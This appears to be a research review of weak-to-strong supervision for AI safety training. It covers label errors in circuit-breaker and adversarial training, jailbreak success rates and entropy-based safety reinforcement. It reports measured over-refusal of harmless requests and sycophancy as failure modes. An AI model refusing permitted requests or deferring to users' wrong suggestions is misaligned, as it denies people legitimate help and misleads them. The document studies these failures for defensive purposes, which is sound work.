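Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced an experiment for studying supervision by a less capable model. It has three steps:

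1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and measure its score on the task (the weak performance).
2. Have the small model label new examples, train a larger model on those labels and measure its score (the weak-to-strong performance).
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels and measure its score (the strong ceiling).

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model does better than the small model that labeled its data. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

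PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the larger model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, so the weak labels produced 60% of the gain that correct labels would have. A PGR of 0 means the larger model did no better than its supervisor. Later research usually follows the same three steps, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

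The larger model can outperform its supervisor because it may already have learned how to do the task in its original training. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the labels only have to indicate which task the developer wants, and the model can do it well even if some labels are wrong.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on 22 language classification tasks. It recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The preference task is closer to safety labeling, because both involve judging a model's replies.

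Adding a loss that rewards the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the labels, improved the language results. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method worked less well in some settings.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student copies none of its errors, the two can agree on at most 70% of the examples. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy. When the capability gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

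The effect of the capability gap varies between tasks. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR fell steadily on an image benchmark as the supervisor's performance dropped further below the student's ceiling. A result for one pair of models may therefore be a poor guide to results for a pair with a larger capability gap.

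*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors. These limits depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The student also should not train too long on weak labels, because it may overfit to them.

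### Safety tests with very small models

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) applied the procedure to safety, with GPT-2 small as the supervisor and GPT-2 medium as the student. The models classified prompts as safe or unsafe, which tests whether a model recognizes harmful requests but not whether it refuses them.

The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so the PGR was 0.025/0.138, or about 0.18. Ye and colleagues then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their labels by voting. The student's score rose slightly to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor's score also rose.

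In a toxicity test with GPT-1 and GPT-2 models, lower scores were better. The supervisor's text had an average toxicity of 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling model's 0.200. The formula for the share of the gap recovered gives (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or about 0.63. Ye and colleagues report 0.373, which is the share that remained.

These results show that weak labels can improve small models on tasks related to safety. But GPT-2 has no refusal training, and the study did not include jailbreaks.

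Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million. They studied fairness between men and women, robustness to unfamiliar writing styles, robustness to sentences altered to mislead the model, and privacy. For each property, they trained the supervisor and student in the ordinary way, then added training for that property to the supervisor alone, and finally to both. The table shows whether the student did better than its supervisor on the property while remaining below the ceiling:

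| Models with added training | Fairness | Unfamiliar styles | Altered sentences | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Adversarial training raised the supervisor's accuracy on altered sentences from 71% to 78%. A student trained on the supervisor's labels also became more robust but did not reach 78%. The student surpassed its supervisor only when it was adversarially trained too. This advantage disappeared when Pawelczyk and colleagues used a supervisor with 70 million parameters.

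LAT with weak labels would add adversarial training to the student alone, which this study did not test. The results still suggest that a developer should train the strong model for robustness directly rather than expect it to inherit robustness from the model that wrote the labels. However, the altered sentences came from tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. A jailbreak usually changes a prompt far more, and the model has to write a reply instead of choosing a label.

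The privacy results show a problem with applying PGR to safety. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, and the ceiling model was no better than the weak supervisor at protecting private information, so the student had no gap to recover. The same could happen with jailbreaks if the weaker model starts out safer, as Llama 2 did compared with Llama 3.

### Newer models trained on older models' answers

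Irpan and colleagues tested a more realistic gap with models that people use. They compared BCT, which trains a model on its own fresh answers, with ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an older model, which they call stale data. This comparison concerns the quality of training answers, not labels that mark text as harmful or harmless.

For sycophancy, the older answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time. This rose to 89.2% after training on its own answers but fell to 81.4% after training on the older ones. Its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 89.1% after training on its own answers, and to 66.4% after training on the older ones. All five models did worse on both measures when trained on the older answers than when trained on their own, except for a near tie on sycophancy with the smallest model.

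For jailbreaks, the older answers came from the previous generation of the same family. Gemma 3 learned from Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that looked harmful:

| Model | Answers used in training | ClearHarm attack success | WildGuardTest attack success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
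|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Older model's | 3.9 | 18.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its own | 33.7 | 20.3 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older model's | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Its own | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older model's | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

The older answers made the Gemma 3 models resist more jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests. They had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resisted fewer jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests, so neither source of answers was clearly better.

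This may be because the newer models partly adopted the older models' level of caution. Before this training, Gemma 2 27B answered 74.4% of the XSTest requests and Gemma 3 27B answered 93.0%. After learning from Gemma 2's answers, Gemma 3 27B answered 83.3%. A weak supervisor could therefore pass on an outdated refusal policy even if each of its refusals was well written.

Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous generation was not outdated enough to cause the damage seen with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also note that the result depends on the metric. All three models had lower MMLU scores after training on older jailbreak answers, though by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. Another explanation is that the older model has to answer questions correctly in the sycophancy data but mostly has to refuse in the jailbreak data.

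### Wrong labels in representation rerouting

Irpan and colleagues trained on replies, so their results do not show how wrong labels would affect RR. Zou and colleagues did not train RR on deliberately wrong labels either. The likely effects of different errors can still be inferred from RR's losses:

| Error | Effect of the loss | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer is missing from both sets | Neither loss acts on it directly | Protection depends on similar examples |
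| A harmful answer is in the retain set | The retain loss preserves its activations | The model can still write similar answers |
| A harmless answer is in the circuit breaker set | The rerouting loss disrupts its activations | The model refuses similar requests or replies with gibberish |
| A refusal is in the circuit breaker set | The rerouting loss disrupts the refusal | The model may give gibberish where it should refuse |

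A harmful example in the retain set is worse than a missing one, because the retain loss penalizes changes to the model's activations on it. For example, two harmful texts might both produce the activation (3, 4) in the original model, with one in the circuit breaker set and the other mistakenly in the retain set. If the copy being trained keeps the activation at (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 1 and the retain loss is 0. If it moves the activation to (4, −3), the rerouting loss is 0 and the retain loss is √50, or about 7.07.

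With the weights that Zou and colleagues used for Llama 3, the weighted totals are:

| Copy's activation | Start of training | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at (3, 4) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Moves to (4, −3) | 0 | 17.7 | 35.4 |

Moving the activation gives the lower loss for only about the first quarter of training, after which the mislabeled example outweighs the correct one. In a real model, the balance would depend on the length of its activations and how often each kind of example appears, since the same adapters have to fit all of them. A few mistakes among many correct examples might have little effect.

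Whether the correct examples can make up for the mislabeled ones depends on how the mistakes are distributed. For example, two labelers might each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful examples that are split evenly across ten categories. One might miss examples at random, while the other misses all 100 in the chemical weapons category.

With random errors, each category loses about ten examples and nearly always keeps more than 80. The model still trains on every kind of harm, and the remaining examples probably protect it against requests like the missing ones. With the other labeler, nine categories are complete and the chemical weapons category is empty. RR's protection on Llama 3 depended largely on how close a harm was to the training categories, so Llama 3 trained on these labels could remain vulnerable to requests about chemical weapons. Mistral's protection depended less on the category, so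 it might be less affected.

The difference grows if the developer puts everything labeled harmless into the retain set. With random errors, training disrupts about 90 examples in each category and preserves about 10. With the other labeler, training preserves all 100 chemical weapons examples. Both labelers found 90% of the harmful examples overall, so a developer cannot tell from that figure which one is safer to use.

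A weak model's labeling mistakes are more likely to be systematic than random. Burns and colleagues note that its errors depend on the example and are much harder to correct than uniform random noise. A small model might consistently miss harm that takes specialist knowledge to recognize, or harm written in code or an unfamiliar language. The stronger model may be most capable of causing harm in these same areas. A developer could look for such gaps by having experts check labels from every category instead of a random sample of the whole dataset.

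More capable labelers also make mistakes. Irpan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of replies with their own on cases they had chosen to be difficult. They agreed with it on 91% of 80 replies to harmful requests, but only 79% of 104 replies to harmless ones. Similar errors in RR's training data would tend to fall near the boundary between harmful and harmless text, where the two losses are hardest to reconcile.

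RR trains for only 150 steps with a batch size of 16, which might limit the damage from wrong labels because it leaves little time to fit individual mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students were worse at copying their supervisors' errors than one might expect. But a consistent mistake about a whole category is easier to learn than scattered ones, so short training would probably help less against it.

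The same errors would affect LAT differently. If a harmless request is paired with a refusal, LAT trains the model to refuse it even when an adversary disturbs the activations, which could make the over-refusal hard to reverse. If a harmful conversation is labeled harmless, the result depends on how the developer preserves ordinary behavior. With Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on the answers in the harmless set, so the model would learn to comply. With Llama 3, they penalized departures from the original model, so the model would keep refusing a request it had refused before.

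### Few examples are not the same as wrong examples

RR, refusal training against past-tense questions, and the guard model for rapid response all worked with limited data. The researchers did not deliberately introduce errors into the examples in any of these experiments.

Experiments with small datasets suggest that a defense can tolerate missing examples. If a developer labels 900 of 1,000 harmful texts correctly and leaves out the other 100, these results give some reason to expect good protection. But the experiments do not measure the effect of putting those 100 in the retain set, where they would work against the 900 correct examples.

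Researchers could directly test the effect of label errors by training with RR several times on the same texts and changing only the labels. In some runs, they would move a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the harmful examples to the retain set. In others, they would move the same number from a single category. In another run, a weak model would label the texts. They would then attack every version with the same unseen jailbreaks and measure over-refusal. Comparing the runs would show how much of the damage comes from the number of errors and how much from their concentration in one category.

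PGR could summarize part of the result. If attacks succeeded 20% of the time on the weak supervisor, 12% on the strong model trained on its labels and 4% on a strong model trained on correct labels, the PGR would be (12 − 20) / (4 − 20) = 0.5. This average could hide a complete failure on one category, so the researchers would also need to report results for each category.

### Training with fewer safety labels

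Some methods avoid a weak labeler by using the model's own behavior as the training signal. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety instincts reinforcement learning (SIRL), which rewards a model for confident replies and uses 15,000 prompts without labels or reference answers.

SIRL measures confidence by entropy, which is low when the model strongly favors a few next tokens and high when it spreads its probabilities over many. At position t, the entropy is

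H_t = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum covers every possible next token v. The reward for a reply is the negative of its average entropy over all positions. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69 and the reward is lower.

For each prompt, the model writes several replies. SIRL subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four replies have entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2, their relative rewards are about 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training makes the two low-entropy replies more likely and the two high-entropy replies less likely. It also penalizes moving too far from the original model.

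This improves safety only if the confident replies tend to be the safe ones. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested under jailbreak attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies had an average entropy of 0.477, compared with 1.161 for harmful replies.

On that model, SIRL lowered the average success rate of 20 kinds of jailbreak from 15.7% to 0.9%. DPO, which needs labeled pairs of replies, lowered it to 1.8%. Shen and colleagues also trained with other rewards to check that the reward mattered. Random rewards left the rate at 14.8%, and rewards for high entropy raised it to 27.9%.

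These jailbreaks were prepared in advance. SIRL did less well against RandomSearch, an attack that adapts its prompts to the defended model. RandomSearch succeeded 11% to 29% of the time on the two Qwen models, though never on the Llama models. With longer training, SIRL can also make a model refuse harmless questions.

SIRL computes its reward from the model's output probabilities, so its results are not evidence about RR or LAT. SIRL also depends on earlier safety training. If a model confidently answers a kind of harmful request it does not recognize as harmful, SIRL could reinforce the answer, and the gap would come from the model itself, not from a weak labeler.

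Consistency training carries a similar risk. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe, because it relies on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt. If the model complies with a plain harmful request, BCT trains it to comply with the jailbreak version too. They avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model had originally handled safely. This filtering requires judging which answers are safe, and if a weak model does the judging, the stronger model learns to repeat each harmful answer that the weak model misses.
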